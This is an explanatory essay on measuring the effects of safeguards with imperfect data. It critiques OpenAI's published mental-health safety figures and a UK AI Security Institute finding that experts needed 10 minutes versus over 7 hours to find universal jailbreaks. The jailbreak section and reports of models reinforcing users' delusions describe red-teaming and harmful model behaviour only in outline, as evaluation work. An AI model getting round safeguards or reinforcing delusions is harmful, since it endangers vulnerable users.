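
Surgical infections show how a comparison group can strengthen a result. The infection rate doubled at the acquired hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 relevant operations, while it fell from 17.5 to 12.6 at the comparison hospitals. Because the rates moved in opposite directions, the estimate has the same sign whether the changes are measured in absolute or relative terms. However, these infections were rare, and the adjusted difference of 16.0 had an interval from −2.3 to 34.2, which includes zero.

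A September 2025 study by some of the same researchers looked at staffing. According to Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, acquired hospitals cut full-time employees by 11.6% relative to comparison hospitals, and cut emergency department salary spending by 18%. Emergency deaths rose by 7 per 10,000 visits from a baseline of 52, or about 13%. Deaths fell at the comparison hospitals, as Medical Economics noted, so the direction of this result doesn't depend on the scale either.

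Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* adds that emergency deaths rose without clear changes in the patients' observable characteristics. An unrecorded change in the patients could explain the rise only if it made them about 13% more likely to die. Deaths in intensive care did not differ significantly, but the acquired hospitals transferred more patients out, particularly the sicker ones, which could have lowered their own count of deaths.

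The researchers think the staffing cuts probably caused the extra emergency deaths, which is plausible. But their comparison estimates the effect of the whole acquisition, including the debt, the new management and any change in services. Isolating the effect of the cuts would require data on acquired hospitals that kept their staff, or on hospitals that made similar cuts without changing owners.

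An acquisition doesn't always change the patient population, so researchers have to check for a change in each study. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found that acquired hospitals' share of Medicaid births fell by 12%. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no change in patients' demographics or risk after acquisitions of primary care practices, and no meaningful change in hospital admissions.

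### The Massachusetts intensive-care law

A 2014 Massachusetts law limited intensive care nurses to one or two patients each, depending on how ill the patients were. Teaching hospitals had to comply by 31 March 2016. Law and colleagues compared the year that ended twelve months before the deadline with the year after the deadline. They left out the year in between because hospitals may already have been adjusting.

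In the Massachusetts units with staffing data, patients per nurse fell from 1.38 to 1.28, roughly one extra nurse per shift in a unit with 20 beds. In a before-and-after comparison, this improvement would have looked like an effect of the law, and it was too large to be due to chance. But the figure also fell in other states without such a law, from 1.35 to 1.31. The difference between the two changes was not statistically significant, though only three Massachusetts hospitals supplied staffing data for both years.

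Deaths followed a similar pattern. Law and colleagues divided actual deaths by the number expected from the patients' recorded condition. This ratio fell from 1.20 to 1.15 in Massachusetts and from 1.15 to 1.09 elsewhere. The odds of death in Massachusetts were 1.01 times what the trend in other states implied (95% interval 0.96 to 1.06), so the law probably did not have a large effect on deaths.

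The adjustment for patients' condition mattered, because the two populations had changed differently:

| Death rate | Massachusetts before | Massachusetts after | Other states before | Other states after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 10.9% | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Expected | 9.1% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 8.6% |

The actual rate in Massachusetts improved by 0.4 percentage points relative to the other states. But the expected rate rose by 0.5 points less there, so the apparent gain disappears after adjusting for the patients' condition. Neither difference was statistically significant. The expected rate also depends on what hospitals record. If hospitals in other states had begun to record illnesses more fully, their expected rate would have risen without their patients being any sicker, and the adjustment would have hidden a small real gain in Massachusetts.

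In WBUR's *Mass. Law On ICU Nurse Staffing Ratios Has Had Little Effect* (2018), Anica Law cautioned that her study measured the effect of the law, not of nurse staffing. Staffing in Massachusetts changed by nearly the same amount as staffing elsewhere, so the comparison can't show what a substantial increase in nurses would do. At the private-equity hospitals, staffing did diverge from the comparison group, but the owner, the debt and the number of patients sent elsewhere changed too.

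## Setting bounds when the causes cannot be separated

When the old graders have left, a privacy policy has deleted the old conversations, and every region has the safeguard, no calculation can give a single trustworthy figure for the safeguard's effect. The company can still work out which effects are consistent with its records and what assumptions each one requires.

Manski and Pepper, in *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, recommend this approach for a subject on which dozens of studies had disagreed. They analyse the same data under a range of assumptions, because stronger assumptions give more precise answers but are harder to believe. They found that under some assumptions, the data from Virginia, Maryland and Illinois did not show even whether the laws raised or lowered crime. Under other assumptions, the laws raised the rates of some crimes and lowered the rates of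 others.

### Finding the tipping point

The chatbot company still has its original summary table. Standardised to the old case mix, its unsafe rate fell from 6.0% to 4.5%. But the company can no longer check whether its new graders are more lenient. Let k be the number of conversations they flag, divided by the number the old graders would have flagged in the same sample. The old graders would have put the later rate at 4.5/k, so

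effect = 4.5/k − 6.0 percentage points

| k | Later rate by the old standard | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.1% | −1.9 |
| 1.0 | 4.5% | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.0% | −1.0 |
| 0.75 | 6.0% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 6.4% | +0.4 |

A tipping-point analysis finds the value of k at which the conclusion changes, which is 0.75 here. If the new graders flag less than three quarters of what the old ones would have flagged, the safeguard made the chatbot worse. Sampling error makes the conclusion uncertain sooner, because with 5,000 conversations per period, the 95% interval for the effect includes zero once k falls below about 0.91. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) gives a general method for checking whether measurement errors of this kind could explain away an effect on a yes-or-no outcome.

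Leniency towards high-risk conversations matters most, because they contribute 0.40 × 9 = 3.6 of the 4.5 points. If the new graders judged routine conversations exactly as before, missing 29% of the unsafe high-risk ones would account for the whole improvement. If they were lenient only with routine conversations, they would have to miss more than 60% of the unsafe ones to produce the same effect.

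The calculation also assumes that the free users' conversations are as risky as the earlier customers' conversations of the same kind. To relax this, the company can replace 6.0 with 6.0 × u, where u is the new users' risk without the safeguard divided by the old users' risk. The effects in percentage points are then:

| | u = 0.8 | u = 1.0 | u = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.0 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
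| k = 0.9 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| k = 0.75 | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

Medical researchers also vary more than one assumption at a time. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two-way tipping-point analyses of missing data in two trials, evoke and evoke+.

### Narrowing the range with outside evidence

A tipping point is useful only once someone has judged whether the graders could plausibly differ that much. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* shows how to do this, using simulated patient questionnaire data. In its example, a treatment's apparent benefit disappears if the treated patients who didn't respond were 7.2 points worse off than the analysis predicted. The result stops being statistically significant at about 4.7 points. Recorded differences between responders and non-responders corresponded to 4 to 6 points,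 so the paper considers a further hidden gap of 7.2 points at the edge of plausibility. A gap of 4.7 points is much more plausible, so the direction of the benefit is more robust than its statistical significance.

The chatbot company might find 400 old conversations from its shopping assistant, with the old graders' scores. Suppose the old graders marked 60 of them unsafe and the new graders mark 54, including 51 of the same conversations. Then k = 54/60 = 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.01. The safeguard's effect would then lie between −1.6 and −0.4 points, before allowing for sampling error in the chatbot's rates.

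That range excludes zero, but it depends on the new graders treating both products alike. In the earlier version of this example, where the chatbot's old sample survived, regrading it gave k = 0.75, which is outside the shopping assistant's interval. The company should therefore look for the old material most similar to the chatbot's, and allow a wider range than the interval gives.

Agreement rates don't narrow k, because they leave out the direction of the disagreements.

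### Cases and staff seen in only one period

In the moderator example, the stayers missed 8% of dangerous conversations both before and after they got the flagging tool. The joiners, who are half of the current team, missed 6% with the tool and have never worked without it. If x is the percentage they would have missed without it, and the stayers' unchanged rate means that the tool did nothing for them, the effect on the current team is

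½ × (8 − 8) + ½ × (6 − x) percentage points

Worst-case bounds use every value that x could take. Because x is a percentage, it must lie between 0 and 100, so the effect is between −47 and +3 points. The −47 is useless, but the +3 limits how much harm the tool could have done. If the joiners are at least as good as the people they replaced, who missed 12%, the range shrinks to between −3 and +3. If the tool also makes nobody worse, it shrinks to between −3 and 0. A company that publishes all three ranges lets readers choose which assumptions to accept.

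The same method bounds the contribution of new kinds of case. If Portuguese conversations make up 10% of the later total and 4% of them are unsafe, they contribute 0.10 × (4 − x) points to the effect on the current users, where x is the percentage that would have been unsafe without the safeguard. Since x can be anything from 0 to 100, the contribution is between +0.4 and −9.6 points. If x is between 2 and 12, like the rates for the old routine and high-risk conversations, the range narrows to between +0.2 and −0.8.

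*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* notes that researchers can also turn a bound into a tipping point by setting it to zero and solving for the unknown value. For the moderators, x = 6 gives zero, so the tool helped the team only if the joiners would have missed more than 6% without it.

Tipping points can be reassuring even when many data are missing. In a study of spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain, only 44% of patients attended every visit. *The Influence of Missing Data on Disabilities in Patients* found that the apparent fall in disability would remain statistically significant unless patients with missing scores were about 17 or 18 points more disabled on a 100-point scale than predicted.

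### The E-value

An unrecorded trait of the users, such as determination to get forbidden answers, could also explain the fall. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value to measure how strong such a trait would have to be. It is the smallest risk ratio that the trait would need with both the intervention and the outcome to explain away the whole result:

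E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the observed risk ratio, or its reciprocal if the ratio is below 1. For the chatbot, RR = 6.0/4.5 = 1.33, which gives an E-value of 2.0. The end of the 95% interval closer to 1 gives an E-value of 1.4.

VanderWeele and Ding give two examples from research on breastfeeding. One study found that formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones, which gives an E-value of 7.2. Another found a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia among breastfed children, which gives an E-value of 1.8. They consider the evidence for a causal effect much stronger in the first case.

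An E-value of 2.0 can make the chatbot result look safer than it is. The formula comes from a limit on the bias that a trait can cause:

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

Here a is how many times riskier the trait makes a conversation, and b is how many times more common it was in one period than in the other. The trait can explain the fall only if B is at least 1.33. For comparison, high-risk conversations went wrong six times as often as routine ones and were twice as common before the free tier, so B = 12/7 ≈ 1.7 for the recorded case mix. An unrecorded trait that strong could account for the entire fall.

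If a company replaces all its moderators at launch, the old moderators appear only in the earlier period, so b has no upper limit and B approaches a. To explain the result, the old moderators' unsafe rate would then need to have been only a third higher than the new moderators', rather than twice as high.

The E-value can be wrong in the other direction when a trait is rare. If a trait doubles the risk and its share of users falls from 20% to 10%, the risk ratio and the ratio of the shares are both 2.0. But this shift in users lowers the unsafe rate only from 6.0% to 5.5%, which is a third of the observed fall.

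VanderWeele and Ding say that the E-value doesn't assess measurement error or selection bias. The chatbot's E-value is 2.0 whether the new graders are as strict as the old ones or miss a quarter of the unsafe conversations, so the E-value can't replace the analysis of k.

Blum and colleagues reviewed published papers and documented misuse of the E-value. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020), a reply to that review, accepts that misuse happens and calls for reporting guidelines. It also notes that 52 of the 69 papers in the review's comparison group did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. E-values are easy to misread without a benchmark, but calculating them at least makes evaluators ask what they failed to record.

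### Limits on how far trends can diverge

If the company still has its old monthly totals, it can use them to bound how much the metric would have changed without the safeguard. Suppose the rate at a constant case mix had never changed by more than 0.8 points from one year to the next. If it would have changed by no more than that this time without the safeguard, the safeguard's effect is between −2.3 and −0.7 points (−1.5 ± 0.8).

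Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, do something similar for difference-in-differences, so their method needs a comparison group. They separate the estimate into the true effect and a bias, δ, which is the difference between the two groups' trends without the intervention. One of their rules limits the later bias to a multiple of the largest earlier departure from parallel trends:

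|δ after| ≤ M̄ × largest |δ before|

Suppose a company with two regions estimates an effect of −1.2 points in the first quarter after launch. Before the launch, the regions' quarterly changes never differed by more than 0.4 points. The effect is between −1.6 and −0.8 points with M̄ = 1, and between −2.0 and −0.4 points with M̄ = 2. The range reaches zero at M̄ = 3, which is the breakdown value.

These ranges leave out sampling error, which the full method includes. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that Rambachan and Roth's intervals tend to be wider when the earlier trends are noisy.

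Their software package, HonestDiD, includes an example on states that expanded Medicaid in 2014. With M̄ = 1, the share of low-income childless adults with insurance rose by between 1.7 and 7.2 percentage points in the first year. With M̄ = 2, the interval runs from −0.1 to 8.8, so the breakdown value is about 2.

Departures from parallel trends can build up over time. If the company's estimate is still −1.2 in the second quarter but the bias could by then be twice as large, the breakdown value drops from 3 to 1.5. *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019), an early draft, re-examined a French tax cut for restaurants. The first-year rise in profits held up under a wide range of assumptions, but the effect after four years was more sensitive to them.

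*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) lets researchers base the limit on the average earlier departure instead of the largest, which a single unusual quarter can determine. Earlier trends are a poor guide to the bias if users knew about the safeguard in advance and changed their behaviour before it started. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) allows for both this anticipation and violations of parallel trends.

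None of these limits is credible if the staff or users changed at launch in a way they never had before, because earlier trends contain no information about such a change. The company may still know which way the change biases the result. If only the safeguard region got new graders, and they are surely more lenient, the −1.2 points exaggerate the improvement. Rambachan and Roth's early draft allows for such knowledge by restricting the sign of the bias.

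### Negative controls

A negative control outcome is one that the intervention can't affect but the suspected bias can. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, present it as a tool for detecting confounding and other bias. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives an example from a study of COVID-19 vaccines among US veterans. The vaccines are thought not to affect infections in the first ten days, so a method that finds an effect in that period must be biased.

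If the chatbot's safeguard blocks only requests for dangerous instructions, the company can use insulting replies as its negative control, as long as the graders recorded them in both periods. New graders and new users could change the number of insulting replies, but the safeguard shouldn't. A fall from 100 to 75 in samples of 5,000 would suggest that something other than the safeguard lowered both this number and the safety metric. But with counts this small, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.56 to 1.01, so the fall could be due to chance.

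*Method Validity*, a chapter from OHDSI, a research network that studies health records, lists selection bias and measurement error among the problems that negative controls can detect. Negative controls can therefore reveal a change of graders, which the E-value can't. But they may not show which kind of bias is present, and *Negative controls* warns that opposing biases can cancel out. For example, the free users might provoke more insults while the new graders record fewer, leaving the count unchanged. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to decide beforehand which source of bias to look for and which direction they expect it to take.

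### When the data cannot tell

If the plausible range includes both a worthwhile improvement and no improvement, the company should report that it can't tell from its data whether the safeguard helped. With k anywhere from 0.7 to 1.0, the effect at the old case mix is between −1.5 and +0.4 points. This range doesn't show that the safeguard is ineffective. The report should give the range, the assumptions behind it and the tipping point of 0.75. The midpoint, about −0.5, isn't a best estimate, because there is no evidence that the middle of the range is more likely than the ends.

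It can still decide whether to keep the safeguard. That decision concerns its current users, so it should use the new case mix, where the old graders' rates give 4.0%, compared with a recorded 3.0%. The effect is therefore between −1.0 and about +0.3 percentage points. In a month with 100,000 conversations, the safeguard either prevents up to 1,000 unsafe ones or adds up to about 290. If these two extremes were the only possibilities, keeping the safeguard would reduce unsafe conversations on average as long as the better extreme had more than a 22% chance of being true. Needless refusals could raise that threshold.

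The old conversations are gone, but the company can still measure the safeguard's current effect with a holdback group, if it is acceptable to leave some users without the safeguard for a time. Until the company has that result, it shouldn't remove another protection on the grounds that the safeguard makes that protection unnecessary, because removing it would be safe only if the safeguard works.

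## Judging published claims about deployed AI safety measures

Outsiders can't regrade a company's old conversations or make it withhold a safeguard from some of its users, and they usually have only the numbers the company chose to publish. For each number, they can still ask whether the cases, the graders, the staff and the model used for comparison stayed the same. In late 2025, OpenAI published enough about its mental-health safeguards for readers to answer part of that question.

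### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, covers three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania (called "mental health" below), self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). For each area, it gives three estimates of how much the share of bad responses fell.

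| | Live traffic | Clinicians | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Real ones | Selected hard ones | Selected hard ones, over 1,000 per area |
| Grader | Not stated | Psychiatrists and psychologists | AI models |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o, an older model | GPT-5 of 15 August |
| Mental health | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (n = 677) | 89% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (n = 630) | 61% fewer |
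| Emotional reliance | 80% fewer | 42% fewer (n = 507) | 94% fewer |

OpenAI reported the automated results as shares of good responses, which rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, from 77% to 91% for self-harm and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. The table converts these to relative reductions in bad responses. For mental health, the share of bad responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

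These figures are easy to confuse, especially because the mental-health test score happened to rise by 65 points while bad responses in live traffic fell by 65%. heise's *ChatGPT* reported that GPT-5 had handled only 27% of real conversations of this kind as desired before the update. But the 27% comes from conversations OpenAI picked because they were likely to go wrong, and the company warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic.

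### Live traffic

The live-traffic figures are the most relevant because they come from conversations with real people, but they are also the hardest to check. OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind the percentages, the number of conversations or the margin of error. It also doesn't say whether it ran the two versions side by side or compared August's traffic with October's. If it compared the two months, the result also reflects any change in the users between them.

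The two 65% figures don't describe the same intervention either. OpenAI credits the mental-health figure to the GPT-5 update, but the self-harm figure to the combined effect of "additional safeguards and the improved model". Around the same time, the company had expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and begun to move sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

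The measurement also depends on finding the right conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector finds 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1,000 ordinary messages. If 20 of the 80 get a bad response and the ordinary ones never do, the recorded rate of bad responses is 20 in 1,080, or 1.9%. If a new version of the detector finds the same 80 but wrongly flags 3,000 messages, the rate drops to 20 in 3,080, or 0.65%, a fall of 65% with no change in the chatbot. Nothing suggests that this happened, but OpenAI itself warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the numbers when such messages are this rare. It could remove the doubt by confirming that it used the same versions of the detector and grader for both models.

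### Rerouted conversations

Moving conversations between models changes the case mix of each model. Here is an invented month with 1,000 sensitive conversations:

| | Conversations | Bad responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model, before rerouting | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Older model, before rerouting | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Default model, after taking over all of them | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

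The default model fails in 40 of the 200 conversations it takes over, compared with 60 for the older model. Users are better off because the overall failure rate falls from 14% to 12%, but the default model's own failure rate rises from 10% to 12%.

Rerouting can also produce a false improvement. Suppose half of the default model's 80 failures occur in its 100 hardest conversations, and the company sends those 100 to a third model that fails just as often on them. The default model keeps 700 conversations with 40 failures, so its rate drops from 10% to 5.7%, while users get as many bad responses as before. The company can avoid both distortions by counting every conversation under the model it started with.

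The effect of rerouting conversations depends on which model receives them. According to eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations*, OpenAI routed sensitive conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives test scores for GPT-5 Thinking, its reasoning model at the time. On hard mental-health conversations, GPT-5 Thinking gave acceptable answers 46.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the August default model and 94.4% for the October one. So if GPT-5 Thinking received the rerouted conversations, rerouting would have helped before the update and might have done harm afterwards. On a test of conversations about self-harm intent, however, GPT-5 Thinking did better than both default models.

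### The clinicians' ratings

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, and OpenAI published no clinician ratings of the August model, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the October update. For example, if the clinicians disliked 30% of GPT-4o's responses and 18% of the new model's, that would be a 40% reduction. The update itself would have removed a quarter of the bad responses if they would have disliked 24% of the August model's, or half if they would have disliked 36%.

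The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, which matches the "more than 1,800 model responses" that the clinicians reviewed, so they count responses, not conversations. If each model produced half of the 677 mental-health responses, and the clinicians disliked half of GPT-4o's, the 95% interval for the 39% fall runs from about 26% to 50%. If they disliked a fifth of GPT-4o's, it runs from about 13% to 57%.

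The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which may help explain why their figures are the lowest in every row. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, two of them would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, about what OpenAI found. If 40% of the old model's responses and 10% of the new one's were truly bad, these clinicians would record 43% and 22% as bad, so a true fall of 75% would look like a fall of 49%. Some of the disagreement is probably not error, though, because psychiatrists can differ about what a good answer is. Where they do, there is no single true rate to estimate.

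OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, but they belong to a network it built. More than 170 members contributed to this work, and their tasks included writing ideal responses, advising on the approach and rating the models. OpenAI doesn't say whether the raters had also helped write the ideal responses, or whether they knew which model had produced each response.

### What a fixed test set rules out

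The automated tests used the same conversations for both models, so neither a change in users nor rerouting can explain the difference. A change of grader is also unlikely for the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), these tests did not exist when the August model came out, so the company ran that model on them afterwards. Rerunning the model also removes ordinary regression to the mean, because any bad luck it had when the cases were collected doesn't count against it a second time.

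A fixed test can still favour the newer model if its cases were chosen because older models failed them. OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. If two models each failed in 10% of conversations, but never in the same ones, a test made only of the first model's failures would score the first at 0% and the second at 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the new model and to define a good response, so the model may have learned to meet the test's standard better than it learned to help people.

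The scores themselves were not stable. Sixteen days later, in the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI published new results for the same two models:

| Share of acceptable responses | August model, first report | October model, first report | August model, second report | October model, second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 98.6% |
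| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 85.8% | 94.3% |

The August model's emotional reliance score rose 18 points between the first report and the second, though nobody announced a change to the model. The test, the grader, or the model served under that name must have changed. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, but it doesn't explain this shift. Anyone who took the "before" figure from the first report and the "after" figure from the second would have included the shift in their result.

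The large gains in mental health and emotional reliance remain after the rescoring, but one of the two self-harm gains, the 5.9 points on intent, disappears. OpenAI marks only the two new tests as rerun for the August model, so the model's first self-harm scores may date from August, and a later change in the test or the grader could have produced part of that gain. The widely reported rise from 77% to 91% doesn't resolve this question. The 77% is lower than both of the August model's self-harm scores in the first report, 87.4% and 80.5%, so it can't be a weighted average of them and must come from other cases or other grading.

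Outsiders can't investigate further because OpenAI discloses little about what the tests contain. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the system card for GPT-5.1 offered "vanishingly little detail" beyond the category names.

The card also reports opposite results from live measurements and fixed tests. On the mental-health test, GPT-5.1 Instant gave bad responses 11.7% of the time, about twice the October model's 5.6%. In live A/B tests, where different users get different models during the same period, it seemed slightly better than the October model, though with low statistical confidence. For emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test but better in live use, with high confidence in the live result. OpenAI attributes the difference to the tests' focus on near-worst cases, often very long conversations in which an earlier model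 has already behaved badly. That explanation is reasonable, and it means neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

The October update very probably improved responses to psychosis, mania and emotional reliance. The test gains are very large, they held up when OpenAI scored both models again, and the live figures are consistent with them. The case for self-harm is weaker, because the live figure covers a package of changes and half of the test evidence disappeared within three weeks. The published figures don't show how many fewer bad responses real users received in any of the three areas.

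### OpenAI's measurements since then

In October 2025, OpenAI cautioned that its tools would evolve and that future measurements might not be directly comparable to past ones. In March 2026, with GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced tests in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes instead of following a fixed script. GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 92.5% for self-harm on the older test, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2. On the new test it scored 84.5%, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1%. The newer model is clearly better on the same test, although comparing each model's score at its own launch would show a small decline. It is still slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Instant, which scored 92.0%, and VentureBeat quoted OpenAI acknowledging that regression.

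OpenAI ran the older models on the new test, so readers can make the right comparison. It also adds a warning to such tables, noting in the GPT-5.2 card that scores for earlier models "may vary slightly" from those published at launch. However, the 18-point jump in emotional reliance shows that the difference can be large.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, uses yet another scale. The company reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in conversations about harming others. In tests of whether GPT-5.5 Instant could connect warning signs across separate conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%. The company gives no starting rates or sample sizes. If these are relative gains, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which removes an eighth of the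 bad responses, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters. On that reading, the earlier rate was at most 67%, because 1.5 times anything higher would exceed 100%, so the old system failed in at least a third of those test cases.

Neither this update nor OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new live-traffic figure to compare with the 65% and 80%. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relayed a newer claim from The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These figures again come from simulations, so they can't extend the live-traffic series.

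OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) is a step towards tests that others can repeat, because the company released the test openly. The test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are severe and 28.3% are emergencies, so anyone can reweight the results to a different case mix. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't cover topics in proportion to how often they come up in ChatGPT, and the grader is OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI retires that model, outsiders will have to use an anchor set that can expose drift in an AI judge to show that a new grader applies the same standard.

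The best outside evidence comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. In August 2026 it published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models that about eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored more than 50,000 conversations between the models and 157 simulated users. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%.

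A change in users can't explain that gap, since the simulated users were the same. But Transluce could reach the older models only through the developer API, because their makers had already removed them from the consumer apps, where other instructions and safeguards may have made them behave differently. The result supports the claim that models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, but it doesn't measure how much the 3 October update contributed.

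The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or left within five minutes of it. The claim includes no comparison with conversations without a reminder, and many users would have left anyway. If one in eight conversations ends in any given minute, 49% will end within five minutes without a reminder. Long sessions may end less often than that, and OpenAI could measure the rate by delaying the reminder for five minutes in a random tenth of conversations.

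The same article describes a dispute about whether a safeguard was switched on. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, tested more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders came late or never. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. A log of when alerts became active for each account would settle this.

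### The 40-fold rise in the time to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its testers pose as attackers and try to get a model to answer requests that its developer has forbidden. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two such tests for biological misuse, on systems released six months apart. In both, an expert found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many forbidden requests. This took 10 minutes in the first test and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

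Both tests used the same type of request, and the two attacks worked about equally well, so the second expert was not simply seeking a better result. The later system's developer may well have built much better safeguards, and the institute links progress in this area to extra layers of protection that several companies had added. But the tests also differed in other ways.

In the first test, which took 10 minutes, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public. In the second, which took 7 hours, the expert had to develop a new attack. The first time therefore leaves out the work somebody else had done to discover the weakness, while the second includes discovery. Attackers care about the total time from start to success, so the comparison fairly describes how exposed each system was when it was tested, but it is a poor measure of how much harder the second system was to break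 from scratch.

The testers may also have differed. In presenting the result, the institute describes them only as experts and doesn't mention how many took part, whether the same person tested both systems, what tools they had or how experienced they were with similar safeguards. A less skilled second tester would make the improvement look larger than it was. If the same team did both tests, six more months of practice and better tools would make it look smaller.

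Chance could also affect the result a great deal. Suppose a tester is equally likely to succeed in any minute of the search, so search times vary widely around their average. If each figure comes from one search, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to more than 1,600. With five independent testers per system and the same average times, it would run from about 11 to 160. Under this assumption, we can be fairly confident about the direction of the change, but not that the true ratio is close to 40.

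The two systems also don't represent a trend. The institute chose them from more than 30 it had tested, as an example of progress in one of the most heavily defended areas. It doesn't name them or confirm that one developer made both. It also found that two recent systems from different developers needed very different amounts of expert time in the same category of request. Part of the 40-fold difference could therefore be due to differences between developers rather than change over time.

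Another explanation applies only when testers help the companies they test. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. This is good for safety, but a system repaired against one team's attacks may resist that team better than it resists other attackers. A second team that has never shared its findings with the developer could check for this.

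The UK AI Security Institute acknowledged most of these limits. It wrote that progress was uneven, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that getting a model to comply doesn't show that its answers are accurate or usable by a novice. In the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the 40-fold figure still refers to two models. But a UK government press release described it as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", and Computer Weekly wrote of an increase "across multiple model generations".

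For a stronger test, the institute would give several experts both systems in random order, with the same time limit, tools and list of publicly known weaknesses. It would report the time to exploit a known weakness separately from the time to find a new one, along with the number of experts who ran out of time. Each time it tested a new system, it would also have to retest the old one with the current experts, because earlier results from different people can't serve as a baseline.

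### What developers, auditors and regulators can do

Developers can do the most, and most of it takes little effort. Before a launch, they can save a random sample of real cases, along with the exact versions of the grader, its instructions and the old model. A random sample avoids the bias of a test built from the old model's failures. If privacy rules prevent a company from keeping real conversations for long, it can keep synthetic ones that match the real mix of cases, as long as it never trains on them.

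Every published percentage should come with the rates before and after, the number of cases and the comparison model. If the test has changed, the company should run the old model on the new test, as OpenAI did in March 2026, and the new model on the old test. With results for all four combinations of model and test, readers can separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the test.

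A published score should be reported with its case mix, the share of each type of case in the evaluation. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined the 332 mental-health conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical test. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them (89 conversations), suicidal crisis for 4.5%, and psychosis for 0.9% (three conversations). A model could therefore fail every psychosis case and lose less than a point on its average score. The paper also recommends versioned analyses that others can reproduce as models and graders change.

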